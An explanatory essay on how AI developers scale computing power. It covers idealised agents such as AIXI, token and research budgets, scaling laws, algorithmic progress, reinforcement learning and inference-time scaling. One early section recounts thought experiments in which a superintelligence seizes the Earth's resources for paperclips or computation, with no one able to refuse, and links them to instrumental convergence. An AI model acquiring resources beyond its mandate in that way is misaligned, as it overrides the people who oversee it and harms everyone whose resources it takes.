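# Why AI developers keep giving their systems more computing power, and how fast capability could grow as a result

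## What "unbounded resources" means, and the terms needed to discuss it

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large collection of numbers. During training, its developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the numbers to correct its errors. Both training the model and using it to produce answers take arithmetic. AI researchers call this arithmetic, and the capacity to do it, compute.

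The leading developers have kept buying or renting more computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Growth like this can lead people to talk about AI with "unbounded resources". The phrase can mean a machine with infinite computing time, which exists only in mathematics, an agent in a thought experiment that nobody can stop from taking whatever it needs, or a real budget that somebody keeps raising.

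### Unlimited computation in theory

Theorists sometimes assume unlimited computation so they can ask what the right answer to a problem is before asking how to compute it efficiently. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from this assumption and observes that AI remains nontrivial. Perfect chess becomes trivial, since a program can search every possible game, but no amount of computation can settle how to drive a car, because nobody has stated that problem precisely enough.

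Hutter's proposed statement of the general problem is an idealised agent called AIXI. It acts in cycles: it outputs an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward, and its goal is to collect as much reward as possible. It starts out ignorant of how its surroundings work, so it considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express. The weighting comes from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who gave a string of data $x$ the prior weight

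$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$$

where the sum runs over every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $|p|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple explanations count for more. AIXI uses a version of this for surroundings that respond to actions. As observations come in, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted them, works out the expected reward of every possible course of action under the whole weighted mixture, and takes the first step of the best one.

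No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether an ordinary program could at least approach it. The weakest useful standard is "limit computable", which means that some program's successive guesses eventually close in on the right answer, even if nobody can know when they are close. They proved that AIXI fails this standard. One reason is that when two actions are equally good, either will do, but determining that they are equally good can be beyond any such program. Another is that the usual definition of reward over an endless future assumes the agent survives forever. A limit-computable version does exist if one changes that definition and accepts choices that fall short of the best by at most a small margin, but there is no way to tell how long to wait for its answers.

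Hutter also devised a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, which he showed to be at least as good (in a sense he defines) as any agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most time $t$ per cycle. Its running time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, $2^l$ is around $10^{30}$. So AIXI defines an ideal but poorly describes what a developer gets by buying more chips.

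A different tradition includes the limit on computation in the definition of good behaviour. In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, pointed out that a perfectly rational agent, one that always takes the best action at every instant, cannot exist in any interesting environment, because choosing an action requires computation, which takes time. An agent that eventually finds the right action is possible but often useless, like their example of a chess program that picks the correct move but takes $10^{50}$ times too long. The agent could reason about how much to reason, as the statistician I. J. Good had suggested, but that reasoning also takes time.

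Their answer was to judge whole programs instead of single decisions. Take a particular machine $M$ and a particular environment $E$. The bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best among all the programs $M$ can run:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs the machine can run, and $V$ is how well a program does on that machine in that environment.

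Under this definition, a bigger machine can run every program a smaller one can, provided it can also slow down to the smaller machine's pace, and it can run others too. The best attainable performance therefore stays the same or rises as the machine gets bigger. We can't tell from the mathematics alone how much it rises or whether the rise is worth the price.

### An agent free to take what it needs

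Thought experiments usually set no limit on how much a system can acquire. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) whose top goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. In an older example, a machine consumes the planet to build computers that will help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits this example to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

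Matter and energy are finite in both stories, which is why the agent takes everyone else's. Neither story includes anyone able to refuse, and both depend on the assumption that an agent would want more in the first place. The case for that assumption rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) contains an early version of this thesis.

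### Budgets in practice

Real systems work under limits that people set, often several at once. Anthropic lets software developers give its Claude models a budget for a whole job, counted in tokens, the fragments of words in which a language model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives an example in which a user asks for a security review of some code with a budget of 100,000 tokens. The model reads files, runs checks and writes a report over three rounds, which use 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens, leaving about 81,000 unused. It receives a running count of the tokens left and uses it to pace its work.

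This budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it to avoid stopping halfway through an action. A separate setting strictly limits the output of each request. The developer can also raise the budget during a job, for example when the user asks for more.

Research budgets are similar but larger. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a test of 68 conjectures connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 of spending and 72 hours of working time, and a tool shows it how much of each remains. A full run therefore costs at most $20,400. Under these limits GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored 3%, or two conjectures (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Epoch AI has also made attempts outside the rules, with larger budgets or differently configured agents, and lists any solutions from those separately.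 The $300 limit was set to make the comparison between models fair, and some people would pay more for a proof.

It is therefore more defensible to say that every practical budget is finite, but that the people who set budgets usually gain by raising them. Anthropic told developers in 2025 that a larger allowance for reasoning can improve answers to complex problems, but that the model may not use all of it, especially above about 32,000 tokens, and any unused allowance does nothing to improve the answer. The claim fails whenever the next dollar of compute produces less than a dollar's worth of results, which could happen for a whole company as well as for a single question.

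### How people count compute

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP. The H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that became the industry's standard for comparison, can perform roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at its peak, in a number format common in training. Ten thousand of them, working at 40% of that peak for a hundred days, would perform about $3.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

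Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where a chip with twice the peak speed of an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Installation takes months, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running. OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. These figures are based on peak specifications (and, for OpenAI, on electrical capacity), so the amount of work the chips actually do can differ considerably.

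Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to produce a model. Experimental compute is used for research runs that don't directly produce a released model, such as testing a new method at small scale before using it in a large run. Inference compute is used to run a finished model for paying customers or the developer's own staff.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of that, or 10%, went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. Running the finished models cost a further $1.8 billion, according to the press reports Epoch AI used. These figures cover one company in one year and are pieced together from journalism, so the 10% is a rough guide. Still, they show that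 a model's final training run can cost a small fraction of what its developer spent on finding out how to train it. Company accounts and news stories often put both under "training", which causes confusion.

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets, here mainly chips and the data centres that house them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure planned by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for 2026 at $720–740 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from companies like these, so their compute bills are running costs. Adding those bills to the capital expenditure can count the same chip twice, for example once in Amazon's spending and again in Anthropic's rent.

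### The loop, and where it could break

More compute makes better models, and researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to that relationship. Better models bring in customers, whose payments attract investors, and both sources of money pay for more compute. This cycle moved very fast at Anthropic in 2026. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI, and its spending on compute reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. It also agreed to rent a whole data centre, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, from a rival developer, xAI.

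In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the loop as a chain of arrows. An arrow's strength is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product of the arrows' strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more compute gave 0.5% more capability, that 1% more capability gave 1.2% more revenue, and that spending on compute rose by the same percentage as revenue. The product would be 0.6. When the product is below 1, growth funded only by the loop's own revenue slows down, and needs outside money to keep its pace. Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this loop already operates within single firms, whether or not AI has yet affected the wider economy.

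Because the strengths of the arrows multiply, one weak arrow weakens the whole loop. Extra compute might improve capability less than it used to, for instance if good training data ran short. Capability might also rise without bringing in much revenue. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that models get rapidly better at narrow, easily checked work, such as speeding up their own software, while improving much less at the broader tasks that customers pay for. Google is a milder case. Its managers concede that AI answers and its Gemini chatbot don't yet bring in as much advertising money as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

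The money could run short before the revenue arrives. The *Financial Times* figures in that summary put the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) at minus $45.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. The big spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Most have not changed their plans, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend noticeably more in 2027. But Oracle, another large cloud company, expects its capital expenditure to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

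The supply of chips and electricity also limits how much companies can buy. Fitzgerald noted that Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far grown faster than the world's supply of computing power by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI puts their combined share of working AI compute at 15–20% at the end of 2025, which leaves room for their share to keep rising for a few more years. After that, they can grow only as fast as the supply does. Governments or the companies themselves could also decide to slow this growth.

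None of these breaks would suddenly stop growth. Epoch AI points out that if yearly spending on chips stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, chips would keep improving, and researchers could still train new models with the compute they already had.

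## How computing power and better algorithms turn into capability during training

The loop of compute, capability and money works only if extra compute produces better models. Researchers have measured this most carefully for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. At each position, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that did come next, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The loss can't reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

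### The Chinchilla scaling law

With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others advised spending most of any increase on size: for ten times the compute, a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this by training more than 400 models on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The team then fitted a formula to the final losses:

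$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP, so doubling both the model size and the data quadruples the computation.

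Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that $N$ and $D$ should grow in equal proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

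We can use the formula to see what more compute buys. With the published values ($E \approx 1.69$, $a \approx 406$, $b \approx 411$, $\alpha \approx 0.339$, $\beta \approx 0.285$), Chinchilla's loss comes out at about 1.92. Of that, 1.69 is the floor, 0.09 comes from the model's size and 0.14 from its data. The part above the floor, about 0.23, is the reducible loss. Now multiply the compute by ten, by making the model and the dataset each about 3.2 times larger. The reducible loss falls to about 0.16. Another factor of ten brings it to about 0.11. Each step removes about 30% of whatever reducible loss is left, so the second step achieves less than the first and costs ten times as much. In general, if the developer splits the budget in the best way, the reducible loss is proportional to

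$$T^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

where $T$ is training compute. The exponent here is about 0.155, which is why the returns are so slow.

The published values were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed, and rounding the results for publication had made the fit worse. The published values implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had used 20. The corrected values imply about 20, which matches the practical rule. They also imply slightly better returns to compute, with ten times the compute removing about 34% of the reducible loss instead of 30%.

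Developers no longer follow the rule closely. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A developer who expects millions of users also has to pay for every answer, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. So developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends, and accept a somewhat higher loss than the same training budget could have achieved.

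### From loss to a capability score

Customers want working code or correct answers rather than lower loss, and whether progress on those seems to be slowing depends a lot on the scale one uses. In an older analysis by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising the compute budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. A billion-dollar model would apparently reach only 80%, and a trillion-dollar model 90%.

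In percentages, those are sharply diminishing returns. But 75% means odds of 3 to 1, 80% means 4 to 1, and 90% means 9 to 1. So beyond $100 million, the odds of success rise by about a third each time the budget grows tenfold, and this rate barely changes. (The predictions were also too low. According to CSET, record pass rates had already exceeded them, because users had found better ways to apply existing models.)

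The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, uses a scale of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = e^{\,s(C-H)}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $H$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $s$ is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Each equal step in $C$ multiplies the odds by the same factor. When models approach 100% on an easy benchmark, harder ones take over, so the score can keep rising. The published index stretches this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

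On this scale, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a gain of about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one unit of the natural logarithm). Doubling compute is therefore associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by ten with a gain of about 15, which is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

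This is compatible with the Chinchilla law. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss and adds about the same number of points to the index. Both gains are steady for each multiple of compute but diminish for each additional dollar spent. The index has no natural unit, though, and the method doesn't guarantee that 15 points are worth as much to a customer at 160 as at 130.

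Ho and colleagues tried to give the scores a more practical meaning by comparing them with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The fit was good, though they call this interpretation fairly speculative. It implies that using ten times the training compute with the same methods makes the time horizon about four times longer.

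The slope of 6.5 probably overstates what compute does with no change of method, because it comes from a regression across many different models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models within three families (Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), each of which used a single recipe. Converted roughly to ECI points, their average slope is 4 or 5, or 9 to 11 points for ten times the compute. That average comes from much less data, only twelve models from one company, and the families differ noticeably from one another. But the comparison is better designed, so the lower slope looks like the safer guess for what compute does by itself.

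### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that took $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP last year takes $10^{25}$ this year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer's training compute and algorithmic efficiency both triple in a year, its effective compute grows ninefold. Matching the new model with last year's methods would take nine times last year's compute.

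Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly, so researchers usually measure how much models improved, subtract the improvement expected from extra compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. Most discussions start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study of hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a later estimate by Parker Whitfill and two co-authors, and one by Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI.

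| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the compute needed to halve | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3× | 8 months | Pre-training only, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and co-authors | about 3.5× | 7 months | All stages of training |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6× (range 1–50×) | 5 months | Capability score of leading models |
| Epoch AI | about 10×, very uncertain | 4 months | All stages of training |
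| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–3 months | Cheapest model to reach a known level, 2023–2025 |

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. After pre-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results, which can improve it a lot for relatively little compute. An estimate that covers only pre-training leaves those gains out.

Another part comes from uncertainty about the slope, which is the effect of compute on capability. Ho and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.55 units a year on their original scale, of which about 0.3 remained after allowing for compute. They converted that remainder into a saving in compute by dividing it by the slope, which they estimated at 0.168, and taking the exponential. The result is $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6× a year. With a lower slope, the same remainder would equal a larger saving.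 Estimating the slope from the LLaMA 3.1 models alone would imply gains of 20× a year, while using only the LLaMA 2 models would imply 4×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

MIRI's figure instead measures how quickly others can reproduce a level of capability that somebody has already reached. It comes from fitting a line through the models that reached each level with the least training compute so far. Followers know that the level is attainable, and can train on the outputs of stronger models, whose own training compute isn't counted in the follower's total. Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and many get some of their score by working longer on each question, which uses inference compute instead of training compute. The author forecasts catch-up progress of about 20× a year, with a range from 2× to 200×.

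I'd therefore give more weight to the estimates between 3× and 10× for the pace of the best models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes two more figures near the bottom of that range. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4× a year in 2025, and a study of the prices of open models found about 3× after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

### Gains that depend on scale

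All these figures assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute on small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this with experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to find out which inventions produced the total efficiency gain of about 22,000× that the 2024 study had implied for 2012 to 2023.

They first replaced the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots, with older ones, one at a time. For each replacement, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, along with the gain from the Transformer itself, they came to 21.7×, but a modern model with all of them was only 7.9× more efficient than an LSTM,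 the type of model that Transformers replaced. The total was still under 100× after they added rough estimates from other papers for things they couldn't test, such as better data.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to a large training run of 2023, at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, gives an advantage of about 350×. The gap between an early Transformer and a modern one, however, stayed about the same across scales.

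The switch from Kaplan's advice to the Chinchilla rule also matters more at scale, because the models they call for differ more as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this switch gave another 3.7× gain by 2023. They account for a total gain of 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year, and attribute 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) to these two changes. For a training run of $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20×, less than the improvement in hardware.

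Much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions could therefore be a few old inventions that become more valuable as computing budgets grow. The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a developer keeps training larger models of this kind, their efficiency rises by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at about 2× compared with an ordinary Transformer. Comparisons with an old baseline could therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even in a year with no new inventions.

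The 2024 study rejected this possibility because its statistical fits suggested that changes in how loss responds to scale had contributed very little. But the largest training runs grew in almost every year it covered, so historical data can't easily separate the effect of newer methods from the effect of more computing power. An experiment can, because the researcher chooses the method and the amount of computing power separately, so I find the newer result more convincing.

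This result rests on a long extrapolation. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Chinchilla. The 350× figure is also sensitive to the slope measured for LSTMs. Few people have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The experiments also don't cover anything invented after 2023. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach later estimated progress at about 1.6× a year with model size and data held fixed, again well below the usual figures. A University of Chicago team, writing in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, reviewed past inventions and found that the largest ones had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

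If this is right, better algorithms could stop helping when compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a toy model. The usual assumption is that capability depends on $A \times T$, algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. Suppose instead that

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $\min(A, T)$ means whichever of the two is smaller. Take a developer with $T = 10$, in invented units. Raising $A$ from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 does nothing, because the developer lacks the compute to make use of the better algorithms, and capability stays at $T^2 = 100$. If the developer then doubles $T$ to 20, capability jumps to 400. Some of the earlier research finally pays off.

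Real training is unlikely to have such a hard ceiling, and Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the pattern is permanent. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for them. Compute was growing quickly, so a method that worked only on small runs would soon have been useless to the leading companies. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that use existing compute better, as university laboratories already do to some extent. Nobody has tested how much they would find, which matters a good deal for whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips.

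### Reinforcement learning

Since 2024, developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method works best when a computer can check the result, as with a maths problem or a program that has to pass tests. Developers used it to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

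There is no public equivalent of the Chinchilla law for this stage. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues described scaling laws for reinforcement learning as "largely unpublished" and asked companies to disclose how much compute they use after pre-training. Outsiders therefore can't confidently say how much a tenfold increase in that compute would improve capability.

In his 2025 essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that more compute for reinforcement learning would improve models rather little, because they learn so little from each unit of it. In pre-training, a model gets a correction from every token of text, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens before getting a single result, pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit of information, or a ten-thousandth of a bit for each token written. The problem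 gets worse as tasks get longer, and companies want their models to do long tasks.

Ord also thinks the gains from reinforcement learning are narrower than those from pre-training. Pre-training covers nearly every subject people write about, while reinforcement learning improves the skills that a company chooses to train and can score. Benchmarks tend to test those same skills, so they may now exaggerate general progress more than they used to.

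Ord's other concern is cost. While reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, a company can multiply that spending by ten and increase the total by only 9%. Once it takes half the budget, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times larger. Spending on reinforcement learning can therefore grow very fast at first, but the same rate becomes unaffordable later. In 2026 Ord guessed that reinforcement learning could grow roughly tenfold before it matched pre-training, and that companies could afford about another tenfold increase after that.

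But counting bits doesn't measure how useful each bit is. Learning whether a long proof works may improve a model more than thousands of small corrections to its guesses about the wording of web pages. The results so far have also been good. Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier on their scale between October 2024 and their study in late 2025 was a reasoning model. The rate of progress roughly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, although the best-fitting date for the change was April 2024, some months before the first reasoning models came out. Their method also produced many false alarms in tests on artificial data.

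Anson Ho and Arden Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute. Part of that benefit comes from spending more compute on each answer rather than from training. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks for reinforcement learning, and that AI systems could help design them. Better tasks would let a model learn more from the same compute.

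I think there is fairly strong evidence that adding reinforcement learning produced a large gain, but only weak evidence about how much more gain further increases in it will produce. Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, so his forecast is still largely untested.

### Limits on data

The Chinchilla formula also implies that running out of text limits how much extra compute can help. If the data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the model grows without limit, the size term shrinks towards zero but the data term doesn't change. With the published values, more than 60% of Chinchilla's reducible loss would remain however much compute the developer used. With the corrected values, about half would remain.

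To avoid this, the dataset has to grow with the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that the best model for about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would have a trillion parameters and need 21 trillion tokens. The best model for a hundred times more compute would need 216 trillion tokens. Developers now train small models on extra text, which uses up the supply of text even sooner.

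Ord noted in 2025 that the indexed web held about 30 times as many tokens as a model at the level of GPT-4 had used. Under the Chinchilla rule, 30 times the data would support about 900 times the compute. But he thought good text was scarce, and that this might explain reports from unnamed employees at leading companies that pre-training runs much larger than GPT-4's had brought only modest gains. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained all their models on less than one full pass through their data, so we can't use their formula to predict how well that works.

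Another solution is to improve the data, which complicates estimates of algorithmic progress. If a cleaner dataset lets a model reach the same capability with less compute, the usual methods count the saving as algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay in which Beren Millidge claims that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, and Epoch AI's February 2026 essay also treats this as a serious possibility. The direct evidence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues describe a large comparison in which the creators of one carefully filtered dataset claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another.

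Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, since a developer can only throw out the bad pages once. They are more hopeful about data for the later stages of training, which companies can commission from experts or partly automate. They also cite the 2024 study's argument against a data shortage, which is that most past improvements in algorithms made each token of data go further, so more such improvements would reduce the need for new text. Estimates of how much the leading companies now spend on data would help show how scarce it has become, but hardly any are public.

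## What extra computing power buys while a system is working

Developers can also get better results after training by using more inference compute on each problem. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this improvement "inference gain" to distinguish it from progress in the model itself. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over everyone who later uses the model, but someone has to pay for inference compute with every task.

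### Longer work or more attempts

The simplest way to use more computing power is to let a model write out more reasoning before it answers, so it can work in steps and correct its mistakes. Agents, which are models connected to tools such as a command line, can use even more because they can run a program, read the error message and try again, sometimes for many hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a very long job needs extra software to condense the earlier work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used such software to keep agents working for up to 50 million tokens, as it explains in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

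The same compute could instead run several separate attempts in parallel. This protects against a single bad start, but an agent making one long attempt can build on what it has already found out. Agents can also combine the two approaches by handing parts of a job to other agents.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds with chance $p$, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ of them fail with chance $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

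$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt's chance of success, $p$, is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success and 45 attempts give 90%. A success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 20, so if each attempt costs $10, a success costs $200 on average. This figure, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, is known as the cost-of-pass. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, lists it among the possible ways to compare models.

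Further attempts at a single problem soon stop helping, because the chance of having solved it is already close to 100%, but the gains last longer on a set of problems of mixed difficulty. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of problems with success chances of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt. Ten attempts at each problem would solve about 19% of them, a hundred would solve 43%, and a thousand would solve 68%, because each tenfold increase brings a harder group within reach. Real models often behave like this. METR cites a 2024 study by Bradley Brown and others in which the share of problems solved at least once often rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of attempts, over a 10,000-fold range.

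If $p$ is zero, no number of attempts will help. A model also tends to fail on the same problems each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 48 very hard maths problems. The model solved six problems in each run. If it had had a 12.5% chance of solving each problem, the two runs together should have solved about eleven different problems. They solved eight, because four of the six were the same in both runs.

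### Recognising the right answer

The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is correct, but the system still needs a way to pick out the correct one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A hundred attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, will almost certainly select the wrong one, and more attempts make that mistake more likely. Brown and his co-authors found that majority voting and scoring by a second model trained to judge answers both stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

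When answers can be checked reliably, the gains can continue for much longer. AlphaCode, an early program-writing system from DeepMind, solved close to none of its problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Sayash Kapoor and co-authors, whom METR quotes, concluded from results like these that there is "seemingly no limit to the amount of inference compute that can increase accuracy". However, the last doubling in AlphaCode's score took up to a thousand times more attempts.

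In mathematics, the check can be a program called Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in its own language. Epoch AI accepts only Lean proofs for FrontierMath Erdős, its test on open conjectures. A separate program confirms that the model has proved the exact conjecture it was given, without extra assumptions. Bad proofs therefore waste compute, but nobody has to spend time checking them. In another project, First Proof, AI systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and the organisers needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 of them.

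Formal checking adds expense because a formal proof can be much longer than a written one. An OpenAI model's disproof of a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model can therefore find a correct argument and still exhaust its budget before it finishes the formal proof.

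### What larger budgets have bought

The clearest measurements come from cybersecurity, where an agent can test whether a break-in works. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved around 8% of the tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than newer ones.

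AISI also plotted the cost per success, which includes the money spent on failed attempts. This cost is high when the budget is so small that almost no attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. A user who cares about cost would stop near the bottom of that curve, but someone who badly needs one particular success might keep paying well beyond it.

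AISI's *More compute, more capability* later tested more subjects. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved software engineering results by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where agents can check their own work. METR's results suggest that gains on some software tasks may also stop at high budgets.

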